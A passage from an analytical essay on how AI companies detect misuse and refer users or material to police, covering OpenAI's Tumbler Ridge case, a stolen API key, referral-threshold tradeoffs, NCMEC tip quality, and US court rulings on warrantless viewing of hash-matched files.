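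Other companies held parts of the evidence. The attacker had built a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. American prosecutors accuse a person in Washington State of giving her advice and money during the last six months, in daily private messages on Discord. The accused has pleaded not guilty. An investigator who could see all three services would have had a stronger case than OpenAI's reviewers did, but no company can see all three.

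The number of other accounts that looked the same is the hardest thing to know, and OpenAI has not published it. If OpenAI banned 1,000 users that year for similar conversations and one of them went on to kill, a rule that sent the police to her would also have sent them to the other 999.

O'Leary's statement that the company would refer the account today doesn't fill this gap, because she made it knowing the outcome. A better test would be to mix the June 2025 file with 99 similar ones and give them to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The new criteria would look well targeted if the reviewers referred that file and two others, but not if they referred it and 70 others, since the criteria would then be catching it mainly because they catch most of the files.

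### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

In other cases the company finds the abuse too late. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, who stole AI API keys (codes that let a customer's software use a model) while breaking into several organisations. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

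In this case, faster detection could have prevented harm, since nobody needed to predict what the attackers would do months later. A stolen key is hard to spot because its traffic arrives under a legitimate customer's name. The company can look for a sudden change in what the customer's software does, and it can cancel the key without banning the customer, who is also a victim.

Faster detection can't prevent all harm. A detector that reacted within a day would have cut the three weeks of misuse of the stolen key by 95%. But in another intrusion in the same report, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The same detector would have been too late, and only blocking the requests as they arrived could have stopped the attack.

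Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which Anthropic describes as the most notable cases, not typical ones. Like the company's study of banned accounts, the report leaves out any abuse Anthropic never noticed.

Even the time to detection can mislead. Suppose 100 operations begin in a year. The company catches 60 of them after an average of three weeks and never finds the other 40. The next year it also catches 20 of the well-hidden ones, after an average of ten weeks. Its average time to detection rises from 3 weeks to 4.75, so it appears slower even though it catches a third more operations.

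Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it credits their safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if its detector had missed the activity. Telling the two explanations apart requires an estimate of how much the detector misses, based on planted test cases or outside tips, for example.

### The price of a lower referral threshold

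After a case like Tumbler Ridge, the obvious response is to refer more people. The following numbers are invented, but they show what that could cost. Suppose that a company's reviewers confirm violent content in 10,000 accounts a year, and that 20 of these users will attack someone unless the police intervene. The reviewers sort the accounts into three groups:

- 100 users name a target, a means and a time, and 8 of them will attack.
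- 900 show sustained interest in violence but leave out some of those details, and 7 will attack.
- 9,000 write disturbing scenarios and nothing more, and 5 will attack.

Suppose also that a proper police follow-up prevents one attack in four. The last column of the table shows what happens if the police have time for only 500 follow-ups and pick them at random.

| Whom the company refers | Referrals | Future attackers | Other people | Attacks prevented, all followed up | Attacks prevented, 500 followed up |
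|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 100 | 8 | 92 | 2 | 2 |
| First two groups | 1,000 | 15 | 985 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 | 5 | 0.25 |

With unlimited police time, adding each further group prevents more attacks, but each attack prevented brings in far more people who would have hurt nobody. The second group adds 893 such people and prevents 1.75 attacks, or about 510 people per attack. The third group adds about 7,200 such people per attack prevented.

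Police visits can also cause harm. If one visit in 1,000 ended in a serious injury, referring everyone would cause about nine more serious injuries than referring only the first two groups, while preventing 1.25 more attacks. Some people would accept even that tradeoff because a single attack can kill many people, and the threshold formula can't determine whether they should.

When police time is limited, a lower threshold can leave even potential victims worse off. If the company refers everyone, the police reach only one future attacker in 20. The company can reduce this problem by ranking its referrals. If it marked the 100 most serious cases and the police began with those, referring the first two groups would prevent about 2.8 attacks instead of 1.9.

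A company can also justify acting on weaker evidence if the step it takes does less harm than a police visit. OpenAI can notify a parent when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults who name a trusted contact. These features are mainly for people who may hurt themselves. It's unclear how well they would work for someone planning to hurt others, especially if the person notified were a possible target.

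### Child-abuse tips that police cannot use

American police already receive more child-abuse tips than they can handle. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the clearinghouse that received Anthropic's reports. NCMEC passes tips on to police and has no power to hold back useless ones. In 2024 it received 20.5 million tips, about 56,000 a day. Meta says it sent more than 13.8 million of them, around two-thirds.

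Investigators criticised the quality of Meta's tips in early 2026, when New Mexico took the company to trial, accusing it of putting profit ahead of children's safety. Arab 48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), an Arabic news report, summarises their criticisms. A special agent testified that his task force gets many tips from Meta but often can't use them. Another officer, who asked not to be named, said that his department's tips had doubled between 2024 and 2025. Thousands arrived each month, often without the image, video or text that an investigation needs, and some described material that wasn't criminal.

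Meta denies the state's accusations and says that the US Justice Department has praised its quick cooperation. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, report that the company's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law for the excess reports. Some of the officers partly agree. The 2024 REPORT Act widened what companies must report and raised the penalties for not reporting it. If a company is penalized heavily for a missed report and not at all for a useless one, then under the cost rule it should report almost everything, which leaves the police to deal with the useless reports.

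The officers complain about two different problems. Some tips flag legal photographs, a detection error that a more precise classifier would help fix. Others correctly identify a crime but arrive without the file or the suspect's details, which is a reporting error that no classifier can fix. Newer detection methods could make the reporting problem worse. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes a language model that looks for ads that seem harmless but direct people to illegal material elsewhere. A report containing only such an ad would give an officer little to investigate unless it also recorded where the ad led.

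This testimony doesn't show how common useless tips are, because it gives examples instead of a rate and came mostly from officers in a state that was suing Meta. Meta's total doesn't show this either, since it includes every tip the company sent, whether or not the police could use it. The number of tips also doesn't equal the number of offenders. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about one user or image, and that its totals include follow-up reports on serious cases.

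A useful official figure would also have to define "actionable". Suppose that, of 1,000 tips, 600 concern a crime, 300 of those identify a suspect and 30 lead to an arrest. The share of actionable tips is then 60%, 30% or 3%, depending on the definition. The lowest figure depends partly on how many detectives are available, so it would be unfair to blame the company alone for a low arrest rate.

### Hash matches and classifier detections

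Anthropic (2026) breaks down its reports to NCMEC by how it found the material:

| Source, January to June 2026 | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matches with known images | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Grooming, trafficking and other exploitation | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained | 254 | 1.7% |
| Published total | 15,079 | 100% |

The three published categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The missing reports could be follow-ups or belong to an unlisted category, but both explanations are guesses.

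Hash matching is probably more accurate than the classifier, because only a hash match relies on an image that somebody has already judged illegal. If 0.1% of the hash matches and 5% of the classifier detections were wrong (both rates are invented), Anthropic would have sent about 13 mistaken reports based on hash matches and 101 based on the classifier. Almost nine-tenths of the mistaken reports would then have come from the classifier, which produced less than a seventh of all reports.

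That is a reason to have a person check the classifier's detections before reporting them, but not a good reason for switching the classifier off. A known image may be many years old, while a new one may show a child who is still in danger. At five minutes each, checking all 2,018 detections would have taken about 170 hours over the half-year. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of its reports a person had checked.

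### Why US courts ask whether a person opened the file

In the United States, that check can also determine whether the police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company searches something and hands it over, the police may repeat the search without a warrant as long as they don't go further than the company did. The Supreme Court applied this private-search doctrine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a case in which delivery workers had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

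The doctrine is easy to apply when an employee has looked at an image, because an officer who looks at it learns nothing new, but much harder when only software has examined the file.

In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had already viewed and classed as child sexual abuse. Google reported the attachments automatically, without anyone there opening them. An officer in San Diego viewed them without a warrant. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the officer's viewing went beyond Google's search because it revealed exactly what the images showed, while the report had given only a general category. The court also held that the employees' earlier viewing of other people's copies didn't count as a search of Wilson's files.

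Other courts have disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's decision in Wilson's case. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that an officer who opened a matched file had only confirmed what the match already showed. The Sixth Circuit reasoned similarly in *United States v. Miller* (2020), because a reliable hash match makes the file's contents virtually certain. A California appeals court had already ruled against Wilson in a separate state case. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on the search question in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

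The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* depends on somebody having seen the same image before. A classifier can flag an image that nobody at the company has ever seen, even as a copy, and its output is only a probability. A court that accepts hash matches could therefore require a warrant for an image flagged by a classifier. Near-identical matches fall in between, because the altered copy may differ from the original in a way that matters.

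Getting a warrant delays an investigation but doesn't end it. Arab 48 cites earlier reports that tips no person has reviewed can cause such delays. Companies could avoid these delays by having staff open every file before reporting it. At five minutes each, Meta's 13.8 million reports would require about 640 full-time employees, who would spend their working days looking at suspected abuse. Meta already has people check some of the material. It would make sense to start with the classifier detections, where a human check removes the most errors and gives the police the most legal certainty.

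### The privacy objection to referrals

Reporting violent conversations to the police raises a different concern, because the evidence is what somebody told a chatbot in private. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai collected reactions to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that it might refer users to the police. Some critics objected to the surveillance itself. Others feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai notes that police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Someone could also impersonate an enemy and type threats to get the police to raid that person's home. And governments could press for a system built for threats to life to cover other subjects.

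OpenAI made part of this argument when it explained why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge user. It said that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if officers arrive unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). OpenAI has responded to critics by saying that it restricts what reviewers can see, investigates only a small subset of flagged cases in depth, and keeps a high bar for calling the police.

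This addresses the worry about careless referrals better than the worry about surveillance. OpenAI's software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous ones, however rarely the company calls the police. People who have violent thoughts and want help may then keep quiet, which could make them harder to help. Nobody has measured how often this happens with ChatGPT, so it's hard to weigh against the attacks that referrals might prevent.

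Altman has said ChatGPT conversations deserve the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison supports referrals in some cases, since therapists in many US states may or must warn others when a patient makes a serious threat. But an OpenAI reviewer working from a transcript may have no reliable way to tell whether a user is describing a real plan or writing fiction, whereas a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant.

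Privacy can also be a convenient argument for a company. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act in arguing that the chat logs should stay sealed. The judge found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act restricts when certain services may disclose their customers' communications, so if it doesn't cover chatbots, chatbot users have less legal protection than they may assume.

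Outsiders can't yet judge how OpenAI strikes this balance. OpenAI (2026) publishes a policy for government requests, which need valid legal process or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These figures don't include reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. Judging its decision in Tumbler Ridge requires knowing how often it makes such reports and how often the authorities find that the person was a real danger. In the letter, O'Leary promises work on transparency about these reports but sets no date for publishing either figure.
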